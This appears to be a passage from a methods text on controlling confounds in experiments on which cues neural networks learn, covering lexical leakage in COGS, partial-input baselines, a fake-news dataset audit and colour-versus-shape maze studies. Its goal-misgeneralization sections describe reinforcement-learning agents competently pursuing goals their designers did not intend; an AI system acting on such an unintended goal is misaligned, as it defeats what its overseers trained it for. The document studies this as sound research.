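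Pretraining is the hardest source to control. A language model has met most English words many times before the experimenter trains it, so it may already know a word that is new to the experiment. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models and sorted grammar test items by whether the phrase that decided the answer had occurred word for word in the pretraining text. For five points of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on items with familiar phrases, and the gap narrowed as training went on. Familiar phrases probably also contain words that are more common, so exact repetition may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests particular caution when comparing models with little pretraining.

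### Dividing words and templates in MSGS

MSGS, the set of sentence tasks that pairs grammatical cues with superficial ones, limits the overlap between training and test sentences. Warstadt and colleagues generated the two from separate templates for every task, and for three of the four grammatical cues they also divided the key words between them.

| Grammatical cue | Key words | Sentence forms |
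|---|---|---|
| Irregular past verb | Verbs divided between training and test | Separate templates |
| Adjective | Adjectives divided | 19 templates divided |
| "Eager to sleep" construction | Words such as "eager" and "likely" divided | Separate templates, with the same three kinds of key word in both |
| Main verb in "-ing" | Not divided | Six sentence types divided |

The last row shows why the templates matter. A simplified training pair might be "The men were hating that the boy ate" (labelled 1) and "The men hated that the boy was eating" (labelled 0). A network could get both right by looking only at the first verb. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for a test sentence such as "The reports that the boy ate were impressing us", where the first verb is "ate".

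This task still allows some leakage because the "-ing" verbs are not divided between the training and test sentences. "Hating" can introduce a clause with "that" and "eating" cannot, so a network might learn that sentences with "eating" usually have label 0 and apply this to the test sentences. The variety of sentence types should make this strategy less reliable, but dividing the verbs would have ruled it out.

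Warstadt and colleagues contrasted irregular past verbs only with plural present verbs, which have no ending. Forms such as "sleeps" or "has slept" would have let a network identify some label-0 sentences from "-s" or "has" alone. For the adjective task, they added test sentences such as "Lincoln was president", because otherwise a single lowercase word after "was" would always have been an adjective.

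The study did not keep the test words out of pretraining. In fact, it made sure that the stem of every word in its vocabulary occurred in the pretraining data. This made sense because the study asked what models learn from pretraining, and nothing in the form of "flew" marks it as past tense, so a model must have seen the word to know its tense. Success on held-out verbs is therefore evidence that a model groups familiar verbs by tense, but not that it can work out the tense of a verb it has never seen.

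### Hedgehogs in COGS

Some experiments depend on the model never having seen a word used in a certain way. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is one such experiment. It tests compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts, by having a network translate English sentences into logical formulas. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means roughly that x₁ is a cat and does the smiling in event x₂.

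The COGS training set has 24,155 examples. A word such as "hedgehog" occurs in only one of them, as the subject of a sentence, and the network must then interpret sentences in which the word is the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". COGS tests 21 types of generalization with 1,000 sentences each. In most types, only the use of a word is new, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this part of the task as learning to fill fixed templates. The other types require new sentence structures. Networks trained on COGS alone scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but 16–35% on the generalization set.

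COGS does not test cue preference, because it has no cue that competes with the grammar and no conflict set. The lesson still applies because researchers in both kinds of experiment infer that a network has learned a rule when it handles words correctly in cases the training data did not cover. If the network had already learned how those words behave, it may not have needed the rule.

In 2021, Emin Orhan reported that the pretrained model T5 scored about 83% on the COGS generalization set. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, objected that T5 had almost certainly seen "hedgehog" as an object many times during pretraining, which covered a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text from the C4 collection. They compare this with Jean Berko's 1958 test, in which children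 see a picture of a "wug" and have to name two of them. A child who answers "wugs" must have applied a rule. If Berko had used "slug", the child could have remembered the plural.

To restore the control, Kim and colleagues replaced the restricted words throughout COGS in two ways. First, they swapped each word for a string of letters, such as "bahufowu" for "hedgehog". They checked that the strings did not occur in C4, which is possible only when the pretraining text can be searched. Second, they swapped each word for a new entry in T5's vocabulary with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network. These entries are certain to be new, but the experimenter has to alter the model and choose the starting values of the embeddings.

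They trained T5 on each version with five seeds, long enough that it learned the single examples of the restricted words perfectly. It also scored at least 99.8% on ordinary test sentences in every version.

| Restricted words | All generalization types | New uses of restricted words | Familiar uses of restricted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Long random strings | 68.1% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
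| Short random strings | 69.2% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| Long strings, alternating consonants and vowels | 69.0% | 79.5% | 73.9% |
| Short strings, alternating consonants and vowels | 64.2% | 74.0% | 69.9% |
| New embeddings, random starting values | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New embeddings, average of existing ones | 6.0% | 7.0% | 37.9% |
| Embeddings that T5 had never used | 5.9% | 6.8% | 40.4% |

Overall accuracy fell by 14 to 19 points with invented strings and by at least 51 points with new embeddings. Kim and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalize.

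### How much of the drop is leakage?

Invented words might be hard to process in themselves, which would have lowered accuracy even if T5 had gained nothing from having seen "hedgehog" as an object. To check for this, Kim and colleagues added 12,000 test sentences that use the restricted words in the same role as in training, such as "hedgehog" as a subject again. The last column of the table gives the results.

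For the invented strings, these results support the objection. T5 did no better when reusing "bahufowu" in a familiar role than when using it in a new one. The new role seems to have added no difficulty, so the word's unfamiliarity is enough to explain the drop. The drop can still be called a leakage effect, since COGS was meant to allow a single exposure to each restricted word and T5 had seen the original words far more often. But it is poor evidence that T5 had relied on earlier exposure to "hedgehog" as an object.

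When the new embeddings started from random values, by contrast, T5 scored 79.3% on familiar uses and only 36.8% on new ones, so the difficulty of the word itself can't explain most of the drop. An inability to output the new entries doesn't explain it either, because about 97% of T5's answers on the new uses contained at least one.

However, the size of this drop does not measure leakage either. Kim and colleagues also gave new embeddings to a smaller version of T5 and varied its pretraining. It scored 74.9% on the whole generalization set without pretraining and 27.9% with full pretraining. If pretraining had only supplied leaked knowledge, removing that knowledge should have left the two models with similar scores. The fully pretrained model did far worse, perhaps because its weights had adapted to its existing embeddings and worked badly with new ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that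 pretraining damaged the model's ability to generalize in this set-up.

The score fell unevenly with more pretraining. It was 51.6% after 50 million tokens and 78.7% after 100 million, and the overall correlation was weak (−0.29, *p* = 0.07). The fully pretrained model also differed from the partly pretrained ones in its pretraining data, which came from C4 instead of Wikipedia.

Other studies suggest that strange spelling is not a problem in itself. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) describes a model pretrained on text in which every content word had been replaced with an invented one, the same one each time. The model's internal activity matched human brain data about as well as that of a model trained on the original text. Matching brain data is a very different measure from accuracy on COGS, but the result suggests that invented words cause little trouble once a model has seen enough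 of them.

The type of replacement also matters. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025), models that had learned logic problems with one set of invented words did about as well with another set, but much worse with symbols such as "x2435". In COGS, however, short, pronounceable strings gave the lowest score of the four kinds, so word-like replacements are not always the safest choice. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the benchmark's logical formulas that also strongly affect scores.

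The experimenter can allow for the added difficulty of invented words by running the single-cue control with the same words and using its score as the ceiling. Some cues can't be tested with invented words. A made-up verb can't be a recognisable irregular past tense, for example, so the experimenter has to hold out real verbs for that cue.

### The same replacement in other tests

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) extended the experiment to two other benchmarks. In GeoQuery, a network turns questions about geography into database queries, and in SCAN it turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Replacing key words with invented strings sharply reduced the accuracy of the pretrained models, T5 and BART, but not that of models trained from scratch.

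This is good evidence that the replacement did not make the tasks harder in general. It does not fully answer the objection about unfamiliar words, because "hedgehog" is just as unfamiliar as "bahufowu" to a network without pretraining. Only a pretrained network could be affected by the loss of familiarity, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of losing knowledge about how the word behaves.

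The replacement also changed which models looked best. Model rankings on the original and altered versions had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.69 on GeoQuery and 0.23 to 0.29 on SCAN. Some of this difference is due to chance, since repeating an unchanged test with other seeds gave an average correlation of only 0.76. But a comparison between a pretrained model and one trained from scratch is clearly unreliable if only one of them has already been trained on the test words.

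Researchers still use invented words as a control. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models extend grammatical patterns to new words, uses invented words throughout its experiments to rule out memorisation.

### Holding out verbs in metaphor detection

When the task needs real words, researchers can at least keep some of them out of fine-tuning. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser, 2026) does this for metaphor detection, in which a model decides whether a verb is literal or metaphorical in its sentence. "Absorbed", for example, is metaphorical in "The committee absorbed the cost". A model could learn to recognise a clash between the verb and its context, or learn that certain verbs are usually metaphorical.

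The researchers removed all training examples of 30 verbs, fine-tuned RoBERTa on the remaining 14,882 examples, and tested it on 20 sentences for each removed verb. For comparison, they tested it on new sentences with 30 verbs it had seen in fine-tuning. Both test sets were about half metaphorical.

| Verbs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in fine-tuning | 0.864 | 0.776 | 0.817 |
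| Held out | 0.811 | 0.573 | 0.672 |

Precision is the share of "metaphor" answers that were right, recall is the share of metaphors that the model found, and F1 combines the two. Random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.5. The model had therefore learned something that applied to other verbs, but a test on familiar verbs alone would have exaggerated how much. When the researchers hid the verb, F1 on the held-out set stayed at about the same level (0.681), which suggests that the model relied mostly on context for that set.

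Most of the loss was in recall. These figures imply that the model labelled about 44% of the sentences with familiar verbs as metaphors, and 35% of those with held-out verbs. Only 26% of its training examples were metaphors, so it may have favoured the more common label on verbs it had not been trained on.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the two sets contain different verbs. Even with the verb hidden, the model scored higher on the sentences for familiar verbs (0.746), so those sentences may have been easier. Testing the same verbs with and without exposure would avoid this problem.

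The control also doesn't account for pretraining. The held-out verbs include "go", "make" and "break", which were certainly in RoBERTa's pretraining data. Kurtyigit and colleagues found no significant correlation between a held-out verb's frequency in English and the model's performance on it (−0.127). This is mildly reassuring, but with only 30 verbs, most of them very common, the check could easily miss an effect.

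### Matching word frequency

When words are divided between training and test, the network may fail on the test words because they are much rarer and it has seen them too few times. The same problem arises when researchers compare models trained on different texts. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on adults' speech to children with models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. CLAMS, an existing grammar test, used nouns such as "author", which occurred 673 times in the English Wikipedia text and twice in the speech to children. A higher score for the Wikipedia models could therefore reflect vocabulary rather than grammar.

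Padovani and colleagues built a new test from words that occurred in both the speech to children and Wikipedia. They sorted nouns and verbs into ten frequency bands and chose one of each from every band, where suitable words existed. They did this separately with the frequencies from each source, which gave two sets of test sentences. To answer correctly, a model had to give a verb a higher probability after a subject that agreed with it than after one that did not. For example, "arrives" should be more probable after "the farmer" than after "the farmers". Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

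| Language | Training text | Original CLAMS | Words chosen from speech to children | Words chosen from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Speech to children | 60% | 63% | 63% |
| English | Wikipedia | 71% | 72% | 75% |
| French | Speech to children | 64% | 78% | 67% |
| French | Wikipedia | 80% | 86% | 88% |
| German | Speech to children | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| German | Wikipedia | 81% | 83% | 82% |

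Here the Wikipedia models did better in all three languages, even on words chosen to suit the other models, so the control left the conclusion unchanged. The size of the difference did vary with the choice of words. In French, the Wikipedia model led by 16 points on the original test, by 8 on words chosen from speech to children, and by 21 on words chosen from Wikipedia. Each set had at most ten nouns and ten verbs, so a few unusual words could account for part of that variation.

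## Finding a third cue that nobody intended

Properties other than particular words can also accompany a label by accident. The earlier checks can miss a third cue, such as the brighter red ink in the running example, so the experimenter has to search for one. A network that uses only brightness will pass the colour-only control, and a count of the training files will show that colour and shape are equally reliable.

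The experimenter first lists every difference between the two classes other than the intended cues. The experimenter then trains a network on inputs that contain neither intended cue, which should leave it at chance if there is no third cue, and changes each remaining difference separately. Placebo edits, which should make no difference, show how much the editing itself disturbs the network.

### Listing what else differs

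The first suspects are properties that differ on average between the 1s and the 0s in the training files.

| Suspect | How it could arise | Answers of a network that used only this |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | The red ink is brighter than the blue | Match colour on the conflict set |
| Area | A square 40 pixels wide covers 1,600 pixels, and a circle 40 pixels wide about 1,257 | Match shape on the conflict set |
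| Compression | The experimenter saved the red squares as rougher files than all the other pictures | 0 for every conflict picture |

If the network relied on compression, scoring red circles and blue squares separately would reveal that it gave the same answer for both. Separate scoring would not reveal reliance on brightness or area, because each goes with one of the intended cues in all four kinds of picture. A short script can compare the average brightness, coloured area, position and file size of the two classes, but can only measure properties the experimenter has thought of.

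### Training on what is left

To look for unintended cues they have not already thought of, experimenters can replace every object with the same grey blob, keep the original labels and train a new network on the altered pictures. If the two labels are equally common and no other cue predicts them, the network should get about 50% of new pictures right. On 2,000 test pictures, it would seldom score above 52% by chance, so a score of 55% would mean that something in the background, position or file still predicts the label.

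The way the experimenter removes the cues affects what this test can detect. Converting the pictures to greyscale removes hue but keeps the difference in brightness, so the network could still beat chance. Painting every object the same grey removes both hue and brightness, so a score of 50% would not rule out brightness as a cue. More than one version is therefore worth running, including one that removes as little as possible.

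Language researchers use a similar test called a partial-input baseline, in which a model sees only part of each input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

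The SNLI dataset labels each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The second sentence alone should not be enough to choose the label, but a BERT classifier given only that sentence was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 88.3% when given both. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the second sentences must contain unintended cues.

A high score proves that the data contain such cues, but data with a low score may contain them too. Feng and colleagues showed this by building a version of SNLI with one code word in each sentence, where the pair of code words determined the label.

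| | B in the second sentence | D in the second sentence | F in the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the first sentence | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the first sentence | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the first sentence | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label occurs once in every row and every column, so a single code word gives no information about the label and doesn't help a model that sees only one sentence. A model that sees both sentences can look up the label from the two code words without understanding either sentence.

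They also found a cue of this kind in the real data. When they gave the second-sentence model one extra word, the last noun of the first sentence, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, and it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of them, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because similar training examples paired crying children with people smiling at cameras. This is clearly not the kind of evidence that SNLI is supposed to test, even if "camera" is a weak hint that somebody is smiling.

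The grey-blob test has the same weakness when a third cue depends on the relation between the object and its surroundings. Suppose each picture has a light or dark frame, which matches the object's brightness in every picture labelled 1 and in none labelled 0. If light and dark are equally common for both frames and objects, neither the frame's brightness nor the object's predicts the label on its own. Replacing the objects with grey blobs removes the match, so the new network scores 50%, even though the match perfectly predicts the label in the original pictures.

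### An audit of a fake-news collection

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, ran a search like this on ISOT, a popular dataset for training fake-news detectors. Its 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers flagged. Published classifiers often score above 0.98 on it, which is surprising for a task that should require checking facts.

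A classifier that saw only each article's subject heading achieved a perfect F1 of 1.000, because the real and fake articles share no subject headings. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. To check that the test procedure was not leaking answers, Verma shuffled the labels and ran it again. The classifier then ranked a random fake article above a random real one 49.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

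Removing the obvious leaks made little difference. Without the headings, a classifier scored 0.994, and removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered this only to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 single words the classifier relied on most, and it still scored 0.926. The remaining signal was the general style of the two sources. Reuters articles often contained "said" and the names of weekdays, while the fake ones contained many web-publishing terms such as "video" and "featured image".

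An experimenter can correctly identify and remove several third cues and still leave most of the problem in place. Splitting the ISOT collection by date did not reveal the remaining problem, because the publishers' styles hardly changed over the period, but testing on a different collection did. On LIAR, a set of short political statements, classifiers trained on ISOT ranked a fake statement above a real one only 54% to 57% of the time. The classifiers had evidently learned little about truth, although some of the drop may be due to length, since LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles 415.

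An ambiguous-cue experiment that took its 1s from one source and its 0s from another would have the same problem as ISOT, although ISOT is not such an experiment. The problem is much easier to avoid when the experimenter draws the pictures or writes the sentence templates, because both classes then come from the same process.

### Changing one suspect at a time

The next step is to change each suspected cue in the test pictures while keeping everything else the same. If the share of the network's answers that match colour falls from 94.5% to about 50% once the blue ink is as bright as the red, the network was using brightness.

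Testing on more pictures from the same drawing program would not help, because they would contain the same third cue. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in research on agent harnesses, the software that determines what information and tools a language model receives. In one test, an automatically improved harness raised the score on 21 new programming tasks by 8.57 percentage points. When the researchers kept the same tasks but changed the formatting of the task descriptions and the order of the fields in the tools' output, the gain fell to 3.81 points. More than half of the improvement seems to have depended on conventions that all the tasks shared. These figures are rough because there were only 21 tasks, and they do not show which change mattered because the researchers made both together.

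An edit can also change a network's answer just by making the input look strange. The experimenter therefore needs a placebo, an edit of the same kind that leaves the suspected cue unchanged. If 20% of answers change when the experimenter alters the brightness and 15% change after the placebo, brightness itself accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

The placebo has to disturb the picture about as much as the real edit does. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which tests suspected shortcuts in image classifiers, first used small changes in blur and brightness as placebos. These were too weak because the classifier's scores on the test pictures were extremely high or low, and almost any large edit tends to move an extreme score toward the middle. The researchers then added placebos that repeated the real operation, such as replacing a background with another of the same type or moving a watermark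 without removing it. All the shortcuts confirmed in the first round of testing also passed this stricter comparison.

Image-editing software may leave traces of its own. To check for this, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) passed pictures through the same editor with an instruction to preserve their content, then compared the results with the originals.

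An experimenter can also plant a cue to test whether the search would find a third cue if there were one. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses arithmetic and logic problems to which researchers can add a cue that agrees with the correct answer at any chosen rate. Similarly, an experimenter could put a faint dot in a corner of the pictures so that it predicts the label 60% of the time. If a network trained on the grey-blob pictures still scores 50%, it has missed the dot, and its earlier score of 50% was not good evidence that the pictures contained no third cue.

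### The yellow line and the yellow gem

A series of maze experiments shows how much a third cue can change the interpretation of a result. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a network that chooses actions, to navigate computer-generated mazes. It was rewarded only for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was in a different place each time. Colour and shape therefore both identified the goal.

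For the conflict test, the researchers put a yellow gem and a red line in each maze. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the line to get there. They concluded that it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

The same study includes a good example of a search for a third cue. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always beside a wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It might have learned to move right or to go to the wall. The researchers then made the wall passable, and in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right, through the wall. They also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident.

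Langosco and colleagues ran no equivalent tests on colour and shape in the maze. They acknowledge that other objectives might explain some of their agents' behaviour, but say that a plausible one was enough to show that an agent can competently pursue a goal its designers did not intend. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, its choice of the gem shows this, whatever the reason for that choice. But the claim that the agent follows colour over shape needs more support.

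### Objects the agent could not see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the agent's input more closely. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, shrinking made the line disappear from about half of them and the gem from only about 20%. The yellow gem and yellow line also differed slightly in shade, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

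A rough calculation shows how much the disappearing objects could have affected the result. If the line and the gem vanish independently, the agent sees both in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. The table assumes that an agent with nothing to aim for reaches each object equally often.

| How the agent chooses | Reaches the gem first |
|---|---|
| Prefers lines, but takes the gem if it sees no line | 45% |
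| Has no preference and takes whatever it sees | 65% |
| Prefers yellow, but takes the red line if it sees no gem | 85% |
| Responds only to yellow | 90% |

An agent with no preference would have seemed to favour the gem, and one that always preferred lines would have seemed nearly neutral. But the actual figure of 89% is well above 65%, so the disappearing lines probably exaggerated the result without creating it.

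To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the lines and gems in eight pure colours and used only five-by-five mazes in which both objects were always visible. These mazes had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Training now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test many more combinations.

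They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first. They also recorded the average number of steps it took, to check that it could still find its way. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach a goal, and a random agent needed about 96.

Even an agent that pursues only one object will sometimes step on the other along the way. To measure how often, the researchers put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it. On this scale, 65% is three quarters of the way from a full preference for one object (20%) to a full preference for the other (80%), since (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75. The 80% ceiling doesn't apply to the original 89%, which came from different mazes and excluded trials in which the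 agent had to cross the line.

Some agents trained to reach a red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they were avoiding the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have mistaken the blue or green line for a wall.

### Detection through one colour channel

The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour.

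| Line offered with the yellow gem | Result |
|---|---|
| Red | Most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Green | Many agents preferred the line, and others preferred the gem |
| Blue | Some agents became much worse at reaching either object |

A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain these results. A green line is no more yellow than a red one, so agents that follow colour should have chosen the gem in both cases.

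The explanation seems to be how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light at each point. Yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both the red and the green channel. An agent can learn to find the line using only one of these channels and earn just as much reward.

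| Channel the agent uses | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both and takes the line | Sees only the gem | Sees only the red line |
| Green | Sees only the gem | Sees both and takes the line | Sees only the green line |

An agent that uses only the green channel cannot detect a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to follow colour. A green line has the same green-channel values as the yellow line from its training, so the agent goes to the green line and appears to follow shape. In both tests, it goes to a line if it can detect one in the green channel, and to a gem otherwise.

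This account raises the question of why the red line did not divide the agents as the green line had. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, which contained unequal amounts of the three colours and might have made one channel more useful than another. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and, as they had expected, the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

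If the account is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because both choices follow from using the green channel. The researchers used a regression to predict each agent's second preference from its first. The R-squared was 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75), so the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

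That is good evidence, but it leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. Sampling error can account for little of this, because chance alters each share by less than two percentage points with 1,000 mazes per agent. A straight line may describe the relationship poorly, or the agents may differ in more than their choice of channel. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as favouring green.

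### Results the channel account does not explain

The most puzzling result came from 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a red line on a black background. Red appears only in the red channel, so these agents could detect the line only there. The researchers then offered them a yellow line and a red gem, both of which appear in the red channel. The agents divided roughly evenly between the two, even though the yellow line looks exactly like the training line in that channel and they should therefore have chosen it. The researchers say they cannot explain the split.

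One possible reason is that the yellow line also contains green, which the goal in training did not. Some of these agents seemed to avoid green lines, so they may have avoided yellow ones too. An experimenter could test this by setting the green channel to zero in the test pictures, which would make the yellow line identical to the one in training. If the agents still divided evenly, the green could not be the reason.

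Another 200 agents were trained on grey backgrounds, where every line was visible in all three channels. The difference between the red and green lines disappeared, as the channel account predicts. But many more agents had trouble reaching either object, so this version is a less reliable test of their preferences.

All the evidence for this account comes from the agents' choices, and the researchers did not look inside the networks to see which channels they used. Still, the account explains why changing red to green reversed many agents' apparent preference, which the original explanation cannot do.

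Using one channel is a form of colour preference if "colour" means any information about light of different wavelengths, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say that the agents' behaviour arises mostly through colour. But the agents did not consistently follow yellow, the colour they had trained on, and those that could see both objects in the channel they used seem to have chosen by shape. A preference for colour over shape therefore predicts the wrong choice for many agents when the line is green.

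### Adding channels on purpose

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly how channels affect what an agent pursues. The agent received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was on a dish, but in the test mazes the cheese and the dish were in different places. The agent received a stack of grids instead of an ordinary picture, and each grid marked the positions of one thing, such as the walls or the cheese.

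The cheese had one grid, while the dish had six identical ones in the main experiments. The researchers added the extra grids to make the agent more likely to pursue the dish. The extra grids gave no new information and did not affect the maze or the rewards.

The researchers then varied the number of grids for the dish. With one grid, agents mostly went for the cheese, even when very few training mazes had separated it from the dish. With more grids, agents trained in the standard way were much more likely to go for the dish. This effect of availability came entirely from the input format. A reader who saw only drawings of the mazes could not tell that the dish was easier for the agent to detect.

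It helps to look at the exact numbers the network receives as well as the pictures on the experimenter's screen. Opening a few of the 64-by-64 images from the original maze experiment would have shown that the line was often missing.

### Goals the colour of the walls

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion to the original maze experiment. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes with squares 16 pixels wide. The goals were crosses, plus signs, diamonds or rings, coloured black, red or blue. They trained 12 agents on one goal each and another 96 on two goals in succession. Agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze brought the total to 298.

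They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with new colours or shapes, and ran 100 trials per pair. They used these choices to score each object with the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players. Excluding near-ties, scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects that had never been their goal.

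Overall, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The researchers fitted a model to estimate how strongly training an agent on a goal with a given property makes it pursue other objects with that property.

| Property of the training goal | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

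The average is 6.2 for the four shapes and 3.6 for the three colours, but the agents did not consistently prefer shape to colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Agents trained on black goals generalised by shape, but this is weak evidence that they preferred shape, because the maze walls were also black. An agent that headed for anything black would keep walking into walls, so colour alone could not identify the goal. The training set therefore lacked the ambiguity it had with red and blue goals. Without black, the average for colour rises to 4.7, which is closer to the average for shape but still below it.

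"Shape" in these mazes may also include a third cue, whether the object is solid or hollow. According to the fitted model, training on a solid diamond made agents more likely to pursue solid circles (1.3) but had no effect on their pursuit of hollow diamonds (0.0), which have the same outline as the training goal. Training on rings increased pursuit of hollow diamonds (0.7) more than pursuit of solid circles (0.2). Solid circles and hollow diamonds never appeared in training, so these estimates come only from the agents' responses to them in tests. The estimates suggest that the agents relied partly on whether the object was solid or hollow. Training agents on solid and hollow versions of the same outlines would test this.

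The experiment does not separate hue from channel either, because red, green and blue each have their own channel. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed and used a single type of network, and they acknowledge that both choices limit how far the results apply.

Agents trained on two goals in succession show that a preference can also come from earlier training. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a property, agents came to value that property more and learned less about the new property. For instance, when an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, the second stage strengthened its preference for red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Comparing the two classes in the second set of training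 data would not reveal the source of such a preference. To find it, the experimenter needs to know what the network learned before, or train another network from scratch on the second goal alone.

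## Varying the seed, the length of training and the accompanying data

A network can pass every check described so far and still be unusual among the networks its training method could produce. The network in the running example followed colour on 94.5% of 2,000 conflict pictures, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a new set of pictures would give much the same result. But "networks trained in this way prefer colour" is a claim about every network the method could produce, and the experimenter has tested only one. The network might have preferred shape with another seed, a longer training run, or a change to the training examples that give no evidence about whether colour or shape decides the label.

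### The run as the unit of evidence

All the test answers from one network come from the same weights, so they are not independent evidence about the training method. Suppose half of all runs produce networks that follow colour on 95% of conflict pictures, and the other half produce networks that follow it on 5%. An experimenter who trains 10 networks and tests each on 2,000 pictures has 20,000 answers. A standard formula for grouped data gives the number of independent answers that these are worth:

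effective number = total answers / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of answers per network, and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between networks, which is 0.81. The 20,000 answers give about as much information as 12 independent ones. Testing each network on a million pictures would leave that number at about 12, while training another 10 networks would double it.

Now suppose that every run follows colour. If a share *q* of all possible runs would follow shape, the chance that *n* runs all follow colour is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

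*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Number of runs, all following colour | Share of runs that might still follow shape |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 50 | up to 6% |
| 100 | up to 3% |

Three runs that agree therefore do not rule out that the method usually produces the opposite result. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that each network clearly follows one cue.

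Comparing two training methods takes more runs than people tend to expect. If all three runs of one method follow colour and all three of another follow shape, randomly shuffling the six results between the two methods would still produce a split that clean one time in ten. With five runs of each, it would happen less than one time in a hundred.

The runs also have to differ in everything that chance could affect, which is difficult with pretrained models. Fine-tuning one pretrained model with 50 seeds shows how much the results of fine-tuning vary, but all 50 runs share whatever was peculiar to that model's pretraining.

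### Averages that hide a split

Suppose ten runs follow colour on 70% of conflict pictures on average. That average could come from two very different sets of networks.

| | Every network is mixed | Every network is decided |
|---|---|---|
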